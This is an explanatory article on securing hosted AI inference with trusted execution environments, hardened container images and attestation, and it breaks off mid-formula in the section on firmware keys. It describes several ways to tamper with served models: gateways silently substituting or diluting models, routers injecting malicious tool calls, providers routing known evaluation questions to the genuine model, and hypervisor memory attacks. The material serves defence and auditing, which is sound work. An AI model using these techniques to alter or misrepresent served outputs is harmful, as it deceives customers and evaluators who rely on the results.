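# Inference integrity: securing model serving with trusted execution environments and hardened container images

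## What can go wrong between a model and its user

Inference integrity is the assurance that an answer from a hosted AI model came from the model the customer asked for, unaltered. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Those answers depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and on the code that runs them. Most customers never handle the weights. They send a prompt over the internet to a provider, the company that sells access, and get text back. The provider may or may not be the developer, the company that trained the model, and it may rent its machines from another company, the operator.

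Nothing in the returned text proves which model wrote it. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Tencent security laboratory, describes the model names in hosted services as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations". Two technologies, used together, are meant to replace the claim with evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware shields from the machine's operating system and administrators. A hardened container image is a package of server software, stripped down and fixed in advance so that an outsider can check that exactly this software is running.

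### A hospital buys a model

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to summarise patient records. It picks a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) that is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The hospital tries the model, likes the results and signs a contract with a provider for the 16-bit version, which takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight. But the provider could instead quantize the model, rounding every weight to a coarser scale and storing it in 8 bits, which would reduce the size to 70 GB.

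A provider can save hardware by serving 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computation), has 80 GB of memory. The 16-bit weights need at least two H100s, while the 8-bit weights barely fit on one. The 8-bit weights can also run faster. According to *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's guide to a widely used open-source inference engine, the engine produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and has to read all the weights from memory at each step. When few requests run together, this reading takes most of the time, so halving the bytes nearly halves the wait. In large batches, many requests share each read, and the gain depends on the load.

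A customer would have trouble noticing that a provider had substituted a quantized model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared Llama-3-70B-Instruct with an 8-bit version of itself. The original scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 88.36% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the 8-bit version scored 77.84% and 87.49%. The 8-bit version did better on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond. Quantization doesn't always preserve accuracy, though. The 8-billion-parameter model of the same family lost more, falling from 20.43% to 15.24% on a harder mathematics test. Average exam scores are also a poor guide to how a quantized model will handle one unusual patient record.

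Some providers openly advertise 8-bit models, and serving one is not fraud in itself. The hospital would object because it had paid for a 16-bit model.

### The path of one request

The hospital's prompt first reaches a gateway, which checks the customer's key and chooses where to send the request. Some gateways belong to the provider, and others belong to resellers that bundle many providers' models. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes how a reseller's router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, leaving the prompt and answer readable at the router.

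Swapping the model at this point takes a few lines of configuration. Kubernetes' *Inference Model Rewrite* documents such a feature for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server software across many machines. The feature maps a requested model name to another model, sends unknown names to a default and splits traffic between two models. It has legitimate uses, such as trying out a new version on a small share of users, but the same feature could send one in ten of the hospital's requests to the 8-bit version.

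The gateway can also change the text. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, describe "silent truncation", in which a gateway drops part of a long conversation or cuts the answer short without telling the customer. Changes are more dangerous when the answer contains a tool call, an instruction that the customer's own software will carry out. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) considers a router that rewrites such a call, for example by replacing a software package with a malicious one with a similar name. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, which found nine that injected malicious tool calls and 18 that abused credentials passing through them.

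Behind the gateway, an API server turns the text into tokens and hands the request to one of several copies of the inference engine. vLLM chooses the copy with the lowest load, counting each waiting request as four running ones. The hospital can't choose the copy, so if one holds different weights from the rest, the hospital will sometimes get the wrong model, depending on how busy the others are.

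Each copy loaded its weights when it started, perhaps weeks earlier. vLLM's documentation lists separate settings for the model to load and the name to display, so an operator can load the 70 GB file under the name of the 140 GB one without changing any code. At each step, the engine's scheduler selects requests, the GPU scores every possible next token, and the engine draws one according to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Changing these settings or adding a hidden instruction before the prompt changes the answers even if the weights stay the same. A subtler change is possible in speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. If someone loosened that check, users would receive some of the small model's text as if it were the large one's.

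The finished text goes back through the same gateway as the request. Whoever controls the underlying machine can interfere at any step, because the operating system can access an ordinary program's memory.

### What counts as substitution

A model draws its words at random from probabilities it computes, so two honest runs of the same prompt can give different answers. Cai and colleagues therefore define model substitution in terms of distributions. Let $P_{spec}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the promised model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the service returns it. The provider is honest if

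$$H_0: P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x) \text{ for all prompts } x \text{ that customers send,}$$

and substitution has occurred if the two differ for some $x$:

$$H_1: P_{actual}(y \mid x) \neq P_{spec}(y \mid x) \text{ for some such } x.$$

The provider need not replace every answer. If it sends a share $p$ of requests to the promised model and the rest to an alternative, customers see the mixture

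$$P_{mixed}(y \mid x) = p \cdot P_{spec}(y \mid x) + (1-p) \cdot P_{alt}(y \mid x).$$

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call this partial form "dilution". *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, treats small replacement rates as the economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while most answers remain correct. If an 8-bit answer costs half as much to produce, replacing one answer in ten cuts the provider's computing bill by 5%. A suspicious customer who checked a single answer would find nothing wrong nine times out of ten.

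The promise is less clearly defined than the notation suggests. Wu and colleagues break it into five parts: model family, version, numerical precision, the settings for generating text, and the behaviour of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. Honest providers differ in many of these. *API-TAIL* lists temperatures, penalties on repeated words and default system prompts, which are usually undocumented, so it counts a provider as honest if its answers fit any of a set of legitimate configurations. Zhang, Zhang and Qin go further and leave temperature and similar settings out of their audit, arguing that changing them earns the provider nothing when customers pay per token. That seems reasonable for catching fraud, but less so for the hospital, whose summaries can get worse without anyone profiting. The hospital needs the promise to specify the settings as well as the weights.

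Under a definition based on distributions, one falsified dose in a million answers technically satisfies $H_1$, but statistical tests on the returned text have practically no chance of finding it.

### Who or what changes the answer

The adversary researchers have studied most often is a provider trying to save money. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise models by their answers and tried it on ten commercial gateways. It attributed 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service to GPT-5. The figures for three of the gateways were 97%, 35% and 13%. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of the medical exam questions in the MedQA benchmark through Google's own service, but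 only about 37% through each of the three resellers tested. Of 24 endpoints (model services at a given reseller), 11 failed a test of the model's identity.

Neither study proves intent. Zhang, Jiang and their co-authors note that a match with another model's fingerprint is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that an unstable service can also produce deviant results. The services they studied also differ from the hospital's usual suppliers, since 15 of the 17 shadow services they identified were run by individuals with no transparent identity. The figures therefore make it likely that substitution happens where nobody can check, but they give no rate for established cloud companies.

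A dishonest provider is hard to catch because it controls everything the customer sees, including the model name in the reply. It can also try to recognise test questions, answer those with the right model and use a cheaper one for the rest.

A malicious administrator is a different problem because the provider may also be a victim. The administrator has legitimate access to the machines and could swap the weights file for a version trained to favour one manufacturer's drug, or alter a single patient's summary in memory. The motive is not to save money, and the administrator may want to change only one answer. An outside intruder has much the same aims but has to break in first. Once the intruder has an administrator's rights, the machine cannot distinguish between the two, so a defence that works against one should work against the other.

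A provider can also serve the wrong model without meaning to deceive anyone. Somebody types the wrong file path, or leaves an old version running on one server out of forty. Cai and colleagues mention providers rerouting requests to another variant under heavy load, which may be well meant but still breaks the promise. A provider that doesn't know about its own mistake will vouch for the model in good faith, so its assurance is no better as evidence than a dishonest provider's.

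### Digests, signatures, virtual machines and containers

A cryptographic hash function computes a short fingerprint, or digest, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line prompt or 140 GB of weights. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The developer of the hospital's model can therefore publish a 64-character digest of its weights. Anyone who holds a weights file can check all of it against that digest, and the 8-bit file would fail the check.

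A digital signature also identifies who signed a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to everyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for the message, usually from its digest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that message.

Signatures and digests don't guarantee that a provider's statement is true. A provider can sign "we loaded the 16-bit weights" whether or not it did, and it can copy the published digest from the developer's website instead of computing it from the file in use. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the head of an industry consortium, describes a customer who doesn't trust a man called Phil and therefore asks him to use a protected environment. Phil's assurance that he has done so is worthless, because the customer doesn't trust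 him.

The usual ways of separating programs don't solve this either. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical machine. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the core of the host's operating system, which makes it lighter. The package, called a container image, is data and so has a digest. Both techniques keep customers' programs separate, but the host's hypervisor or administrator can ordinarily read and change what runs inside them.

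TEEs reverse that arrangement. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes hardware that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. This is meant to protect code and data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. In attestation, the processor uses a key that the chip maker vouches for to sign a digest of the software it started, so the evidence no longer comes from Phil.

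This protection covers two properties, integrity (nobody has altered the data) and confidentiality (nobody has read it). The hospital wants both for its patient records but needs only integrity for the weights, since the developer has published them. One mechanism can provide both properties. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* argues for putting routers inside TEEs because a router's host that cannot read an encrypted tool call cannot rewrite it to do what the host wants.

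### Safety tests and the deployed model

Developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous or biased behaviour, and a hospital may rely on the results. Those results apply to the hospital's service only if it runs the tested version of the model at the same precision and with the same settings. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization or further training can unintentionally affect safety. In their audit of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues found harmfulness scores about 0.23 points below the official model's in some cases and nearly twice as high in others. A researcher who published results from those endpoints would have attributed another system's behaviour to the official model.

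Testing the live service gives only limited assurance that it runs the tested model. Wu and colleagues point out that if the test questions are public, a provider can use a lookup table to send those questions to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the questions secret only delays this, because the provider sees each one as it arrives. Dangerous behaviour may also be rare, in which case a service can closely match the tested model on ordinary prompts and still behave dangerously on others. A digest of the tested weights in the test report, plus evidence that the hospital's server loaded a file with that digest, would link the service to the tested model more firmly.

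### Four questions for the evidence

Evidence of that kind has to settle four questions, and a good answer to one doesn't make up for a bad answer to another.

1. Is the hardware genuine? Software that merely imitates a protected processor could report any digest its owner liked.
2. Is the code the approved code? A genuine processor will shield a program that shortens answers or rewrites tool calls just as well as an honest one.
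3. Are the weights and settings the intended ones? The approved engine will load the 70 GB file as readily as the 140 GB file.
4. Did this answer come from that process? The provider could keep one flawless server for inspections and answer the hospital from another, or a gateway could change the text on its way back.

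## How a processor and a GPU isolate a running model

Proof that a server started the right software is useful only if nobody can change that software afterwards. An administrator who controls the hypervisor of an ordinary virtual machine could overwrite the hospital's weights, or a single word of an answer, while the inference engine runs.

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine that the processor protects from the hypervisor that runs it. The hypervisor still decides when the CVM runs and supplies its memory and devices, but it should not be able to read what the CVM computes or alter it undetected. AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

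### Encrypting the memory

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a random encryption key for each CVM. It loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit between the processor and the memory chips, over a connection that the hypervisor can't use. The hardware tags every memory access a CVM makes with that CVM's identifying number, which the controller uses to pick the key. The controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so data in the processor's caches stays readable.

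The encryption also depends on the memory address, so the same block of data stored at two addresses produces two different ciphertexts (encrypted forms). If an attacker copies ciphertext from one address to another, it decrypts to nonsense.

The processor's registers, which hold the values in use at that moment, including the address of the next instruction, also need protection. Whenever the hypervisor takes over, the hardware saves the CVM's registers in an encrypted page that the hypervisor can't write to. Otherwise the hypervisor could change which instruction the program runs next without altering the rest of its memory.

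### Checking who owns each page

Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading memory but not from rearranging it. A CVM refers to its memory by guest addresses, and on AMD machines the hypervisor keeps the table that translates them into physical locations. Asad and colleagues list four attacks that this control allows, none of which requires the key:

- **Remapping:** the hypervisor points a guest address at a different physical page.
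- **Replay:** it saves a page's ciphertext and puts the old copy back later.
- **Aliasing:** it makes two guest addresses share one physical page, so that a write to one changes the other.
- **Corruption:** it writes random bytes over a page.

Replay is a particular problem because the old ciphertext decrypts correctly. If the page held the engine's settings, the hypervisor could restore an earlier sampling temperature and the engine would use it.

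AMD's first two generations of the technology had no defence against these attacks. SEV-SNP added the Reverse Map Table, which has one 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records which CVM owns the page, the guest address where the page belongs, and whether the CVM has accepted it. The hypervisor can assign a page to a CVM, but each assignment clears the acceptance mark, and only the CVM can set it again.

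Suppose some of the engine's code is at guest address A, which maps to physical page X. To make the engine read page Y instead, the hypervisor assigns Y to the same CVM at address A and changes the translation table.

1. The engine reads address A, and the translation now leads to Y.
2. The processor looks up Y's entry. The owner and the address match, but the acceptance mark is missing.
3. The processor blocks the read and raises an exception inside the CVM.
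4. The CVM's operating system has already accepted a page at A, so it can tell that the hypervisor has swapped the page, and it should stop.

The last step depends on the guest operating system, which belongs to the serving image, so part of the integrity guarantee depends on it too. If the guest accepted the new page, the hypervisor could from then on switch between X and Y at each access. Asad and colleagues therefore insist that a guest must never accept the same address twice.

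The processor checks the table whenever a CVM reads or writes its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to a CVM's page. It skips this ownership check when the hypervisor only reads, because encryption keeps the data confidential and the hypervisor would get ciphertext. The check provides most of the integrity protection.

That check happens in the processor, so it can't stop someone from changing bits directly in the memory chips. The altered ciphertext decrypts to garbage, which the application has to detect. A damaged program would probably crash, but with damaged weights the engine might keep running, multiply by the wrong numbers, and return a worse answer.

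### Intel's counterpart

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how Intel puts its own signed software, the TDX Module, between the hypervisor and the CVM. The hypervisor has to call this module to build, start or shut down a CVM. The module records which CVM owns each physical page in its Physical Address Metadata Table. This table plays much the same role as AMD's Reverse Map Table, but Intel's signed software maintains it.

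TDX also encrypts each CVM's memory with its own key and has two levels of integrity protection. Logical integrity uses one extra bit per small block of memory to mark the block as belonging to a CVM, which guards against other software on the machine. Cryptographic integrity adds a short authentication tag computed with a secret key, so the processor can also detect a block altered in the memory chips. Cheng and colleagues state that TDX has no defence against physical rollback, in which an attacker with physical access restores an old block together with its old tag.

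### Ways into the machine that remain open

A CVM marks some memory pages as shared so that it can receive prompts and return answers. Neither the encryption nor the ownership check covers these pages, so software in the CVM has to encrypt data itself before writing it to them and treat anything it reads from them as untrusted. For example, when it queries the hypervisor for the processor's features, it compares the reply with a list that the hardware measured at launch.

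An administrator may also be able to get in through the CVM's own software. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can normally use the standard command `kubectl exec` to open a session inside a CVM with full rights. The memory protection doesn't prevent this, because software inside the CVM carries out the request. To protect secrets from the administrator, their system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own check, and it disables memory dumps. A simpler way to protect integrity is to use a serving image that doesn't accept such sessions.

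### Bringing the GPU inside the boundary

The GPU does nearly all of a large language model's arithmetic, but it is outside the processor's protection. The processor and GPU communicate over PCIe, a standard connection that the host can watch and interfere with. The weights can't stay encrypted during computation because the GPU needs their actual values.

Nvidia introduced a confidential mode for its GPUs with the H100 (Hopper) generation. The mode works only with a CVM. Nvidia has published little about the internals. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and the Ohio State University, presented at MLSys 2026. They pieced the design together from Nvidia's patents and talks, the open-source parts of its driver, and their own experiments.

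Three small processors inside the GPU do most of the security work:

- The **Foundation Security Processor (FSP)** starts first and checks the firmware for the next stage.
- The **GPU System Processor (GSP)** manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the CVM.
- The **Secure Processor (SEC2)** checks signed commands from the CVM, decrypts data and wipes memory before reuse.

Start-up is a chain of signature checks. The FSP's permanent code authenticates the FSP's own firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it as well. The Nvidia driver, which runs inside the CVM, then supplies the firmware for the GSP. The FSP verifies the first piece, and that piece verifies the rest. An administrator would need Nvidia's signature to get modified firmware past these checks. According to an Nvidia talk, the FSP switches on confidential mode, but the company's patents describe SEC2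 as doing so. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless because a customer has to trust both components.

The driver and the GSP then establish a master secret through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for identifying a device and setting up an encrypted session with it. The messages pass through the host without revealing the secret to it. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has separate keys for each direction.

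Finally, the GPU closes most of its memory to the host. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, gives 90% as an example of how much of the memory this Compute Protected Region can cover. A hardware firewall blocks direct access to the region from outside, and once a computing unit has used the region, the GPU stops it from accessing unprotected memory. Nvidia relies on access control and leaves the contents unencrypted because the memory chips share a sealed package with the GPU.

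### One prompt and one token

When a model fits on a single H100 and its weights are already in the protected region, a prompt passes through the system as follows.

1. The prompt arrives encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and lands in shared memory. If the encrypted connection ends inside the CVM and not at a gateway, the host sees only ciphertext. The CVM copies the prompt into private memory and decrypts it.
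2. The inference engine turns the text into token numbers. Nvidia's software encrypts them with a key for transfers to the GPU, attaches an authentication tag and puts the result in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can also reach.
3. A copy engine fetches the data over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the token numbers into the protected region.
4. The CVM tells the GPU which computation to run, and the GPU scores every possible next token using the unencrypted weights.
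5. Suppose the GPU also makes the random draw. A copy engine encrypts the chosen token's number with a key for the opposite direction and places it in the staging buffer. The software in the CVM checks the tag and decrypts the number.
6. The engine turns the number back into text and sends it to the customer over TLS. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for each further token.

According to Schambach and colleagues, the transfers use AES-256-GCM, which both encrypts and authenticates data. If the host changes one bit in the staging buffer, the authentication tag no longer matches. Each channel also advances a counter with every message and uses it in the encryption, so the host can't replay an earlier token. The transfers are therefore better protected than AMD's main memory, where altered ciphertext decrypts to garbage without raising an error. The engine loads the weights over the same route.

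Part of this description is inference, because the software that moves prompts and weights belongs to CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source platform for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues saw it collect the expected keys but couldn't trace how it used them, and they call their account of this transfer speculation.

A newer design, Trusted I/O, would eliminate the staging buffer. Once authenticated, the GPU would read the CVM's private memory directly over a PCIe link encrypted by the hardware. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, still used staging buffers as of version 590 of Nvidia's driver. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication.

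### Models that need several GPUs

The hospital's 140 GB of weights need at least two H100s, which must exchange intermediate results for every token. They do this over a set of switches and NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs.

Early software for the H100 allowed only one confidential GPU per CVM. A later option, Protected PCIe, allows several, but it encrypts only the PCIe traffic, leaving data on NVLink unencrypted for speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study from the confidential-computing vendor Phala, explains that the operator gives the whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and so treats the links as private. This keeps other customers out, but someone who can tap the links or switches could still change the numbers partway through the model's computation.

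Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, which reduces the link's bandwidth by about 10 to 18%, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Yin and Wang tested a server with eight B300s, a Blackwell model, and ran CVMs with two GPUs each simultaneously on the same switches. However, the host runs the program that configures those switches, and a CVM can't yet verify that program or the routes it sets, so the customer has to trust the operator's account of how the switches connect its GPUs.

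The hospital could avoid the problem by renting a larger GPU. Each of Yin and Wang's B300s had 267 GiB of usable memory, enough to hold the whole 16-bit model.

### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers found

Gu and colleagues tested the H100's protection on a server with eight H100s and two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP enabled. Their setup didn't support several confidential GPUs at once, so they assigned just one to a CVM. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, swapped in a modified encryption library to see when CUDA used it, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host would.

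One experiment tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, which configure the device. The researchers read the entire 16 MB register space 4 bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned error codes, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. Nvidia doesn't document all its registers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these are dangerous. The researchers ask the company to explain them.

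They then examined six paths by which data travels between the CVM and the GPU.

| Data path | What it carries | What remained exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Queue positions and message headers, which the host can read and change |
| Transfers through the GSP | Reads and writes of GPU memory | Timing that distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
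| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage the address space shared by CPU and GPU | The SEC2 command queue's pointers and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Signed commands to wipe freed memory | The commands, which the host can read, and the completion signals, which it can change |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

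The calls to the GSP are the clearest integrity problem. The driver encrypts the contents of each command, so the host can't rewrite them. But the host can change the markers that show which command comes next, which may let it make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. An attacker can easily find the queue by scanning shared memory for a page that begins with its own address, because the driver leaves a table of memory addresses there that lists itself first.

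In the unified-memory path, the host could try to point SEC2 at a forged list of commands, but SEC2 checks signatures and should reject the list. The memory-scrubbing path is weaker because SEC2 can't encrypt its completion signals, so a host could tamper with them.

Gu and colleagues describe the overall result as a partial loss of integrity. They don't demonstrate an attack that changes a model's weights or answers, but they couldn't inspect the path that carries the weights and prompts, so they don't rule one out. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and hiding the differences in timing.

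The researchers disclosed all their findings to Nvidia's product security team, and they don't mention a reply in the paper. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for memory scrubbing, while older ones reused a key from another channel, but they don't say that their disclosure prompted the change.

### Two ways to include an accelerator

Nvidia's arrangement is one of several possible designs. The white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) groups these designs by whether the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) has its own TEE.

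An accelerator with native TEE support isolates its own memory, decrypts its own inputs and produces its own attestation. This design has two versions. In the first, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights and prompts, so the host handles only ciphertext and its software needs no TEE. In the second, a program on the CPU also handles the unencrypted data, so the CPU needs a TEE as well. The route traced above uses the second version, because the inference engine in the CVM prepares the tokens and handles the results. The first version would leave less software to trust, but the accelerator would have to do all the work on unencrypted data that the engine now does on the CPU.

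An accelerator without these features can instead sit behind a trusted component on the CPU side. The processor or hypervisor may allow only the TEE to use the connection to the accelerator, or the operator may treat a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because data reaches the accelerator unencrypted. They are mainly concerned with confidentiality, but the same gap affects integrity. Access rules can keep other programs away from the accelerator, but without encryption or authentication tags, the system cannot detect whether someone has altered the data in transit. The approach would suit an operator whose accelerators have no confidential mode and whose customers worry more about other software on the machine than about people with access to the hardware.

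Their paper leaves out the links between accelerators, so neither design settles what happens when a model needs more than one.

### What the vendors exclude

AMD, Intel and Nvidia don't promise availability. The host controls power and scheduling, so it can always stop a CVM. The hospital might then receive no summary, but it would notice that failure.

The vendors also exclude many side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing or power use. For instance, a hypervisor can still see when a CVM accesses a memory page. Side channels mostly threaten confidentiality. Intel's exclusion of fault injection matters more for integrity, because an attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply at the right moment may make it compute incorrectly.

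The three companies treat physical attacks differently. Intel's threat model includes an attacker who probes the memory bus, but Intel provides no defence against rollback. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD assumes that whoever houses the machine won't attack its memory bus or open its chips. Nvidia's threat model includes tampering on PCIe but excludes opening the GPU's package to probe the connection to its memory, which Gu and colleagues note would probably destroy the chip. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on the memory bus and on firmware, so these exclusions matter in practice.

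Isolation also does not fix faults in the software it protects, such as a bug that lets a specially written prompt take control of the inference engine. The customer still has to trust the chip makers, including their designs, firmware and signing keys. The hospital has to trust Nvidia and either AMD or Intel.

Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's position is odd. In most clouds, the same company runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so the customer has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware while distrusting it as the operator of the software.

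## How attestation proves what software was started

The hospital can't see whether its provider switched these protections on, or what software the provider loaded into the CVM. Attestation is meant to let the hospital check both. The processor signs a measurement (a digest) of the loaded software, and the hospital, or a service it trusts, compares that measurement with the expected one.

### The exchange, step by step

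*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334, 2023) sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the internet's technical standards. It defines an attester, which produces evidence about itself; a verifier, which evaluates that evidence; and a relying party, which acts on the result. In the hospital's case, the server is the attester and the hospital's client software is the relying party. The chip maker is an endorser, because it vouches for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence. One party can hold several roles, so the hospital could also run the verifier.

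On a server with AMD's SEV-SNP, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. Software in the CVM puts the nonce in a 64-byte field and asks the AMD Secure Processor for a report. The request uses an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor can't change it.
3. The Secure Processor adds the launch measurement, the firmware versions and the CVM's settings, signs the report and returns it. The report is about 1 KB long.
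4. The verifier checks the signature and the chain of certificates behind it.
5. It checks that the firmware is no older than the oldest version it accepts.
6. It checks that debugging is off.
7. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurement with the reference value for the approved software.
8. It accepts the server if every check passes and otherwise refuses it.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a provider could record one good report and send it to every customer for months.

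The certificate chain has three levels. AMD's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate of the key that signed the report. The verifier can download all three certificates from AMD, but Asad and colleagues recommend storing a copy of the root certificate with the verifier, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake root and a complete chain beneath it. The verifier should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. A verifier that skipped the signature check would accept an unsigned report, which a provider can produce by turning off signing with the chip's key. Such a report contains zeros where the signature should be, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025).

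The debugging check matters because a CVM's owner can allow the hypervisor to debug it, and the hypervisor can then have the Secure Processor decrypt the CVM's memory or write to it. The launch measurement doesn't cover this setting, so a server with debugging on can produce the right measurement even though the hypervisor can alter any of its answers.

### How the measurement builds up

A CVM starts from many megabytes of software, but the report has room for only one 48-byte measurement. The hardware therefore adds each component to a running digest:

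$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \parallel H(\text{component}))$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\parallel$ joins two strings end to end. AMD's Secure Processor does this page by page with SHA-384, which is related to SHA-256 but produces a longer digest. At each step it hashes the previous digest together with the page's guest address, type, access permissions and a digest of its contents. Loading the same code at a different address or in a different order produces a different final digest.

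A simplified example that replaces the hash with arithmetic shows how one change spreads. Each step multiplies the old value by 31, adds a number that stands for the component's digest, and keeps the last three digits. If an administrator adds `init=/bin/sh` to the kernel command line, the list of settings that Linux reads as it starts, the server will open a command shell instead of running its normal start-up program. The number for the command line changes from 236 to 648, while the numbers for the other components stay the same.

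| Component, in loading order | Its number | Approved boot | Altered boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 87 | 859 | 859 |
| Command line | 236, altered to 648 | 865 | 277 |
| Initial RAM disk | 555 | 370 | 142 |

The last component is identical in both boots, but the final values differ because they also depend on the earlier components. The verifier receives 142 instead of the expected 370, so it refuses the server.

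The toy arithmetic is easy to cheat. If the administrator replaced the RAM disk with one numbered 783, the altered boot would also end at 370. With SHA-384, the administrator would have to find a file whose digest cancels out an earlier change, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical launch covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small file system for start-up), the command line and the processor's starting state. It leaves out anything the server loads later, such as file systems on disk and code from the network. The hospital's 140 GB of weights would normally be loaded later too, so a correct launch measurement doesn't verify them unless the measured software checks them itself. The Secure Processor also leaves out the random keys it creates for each CVM, because including them would make the measurement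 different at every launch of the same image.

Later software can extend the chain of measurements. Birkholz and colleagues describe layered attestation, in which each stage of start-up measures the next before running it. A stage must not be able to change its own measurement. Intel TDX has one measurement register for the CVM's initial contents and four more that software inside the CVM can extend using the formula above. Software can't set these four registers to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the entry that an uncompromised earlier stage made about it.

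To get the reference value, someone has to perform the same calculation on the approved components. Asad and colleagues mention a tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes the expected AMD measurement from the firmware, kernel, RAM disk, command line and number of virtual processors. The components have to match bit for bit, so a different build date stored in the kernel file is enough to make a server that hasn't been tampered with fail the check.

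An altered server is already running by the time a verifier refuses it. This does little harm if the hospital hasn't sent anything yet, but AMD's optional Identity Block can prevent the launch altogether. The owner of the CVM signs the expected measurement and settings in advance, and the Secure Processor stops the launch if the actual ones don't match. Later reports include a digest of the owner's signing key, so a verifier can accept any image launched under that key without keeping a list of every approved measurement. However, it must trust the key's holder to sign only good images.

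### Why old firmware can't pose as new

The Secure Processor's firmware generates the report, so a security hole in that firmware could let an attacker forge reports. AMD fixes such holes with updates. The verifier's check on the firmware version is useful only if old, vulnerable firmware can't produce a report that lists the new version.

Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that each chip in AMD's earlier design signed all its attestation reports with one fixed key, and that the firmware version was just a field in the report. An attacker could therefore reinstall an old version with a known vulnerability, steal the key and sign reports listing any version.

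SEV-SNP uses a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) instead. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines it as a private key unique to each chip running a specific combination of firmware versions. The chip derives it from a secret root seed by repeated hashing. For a single piece of firmware with versions numbered from 0 to 255, the scheme is

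$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{v-1} = H(s_v),$$

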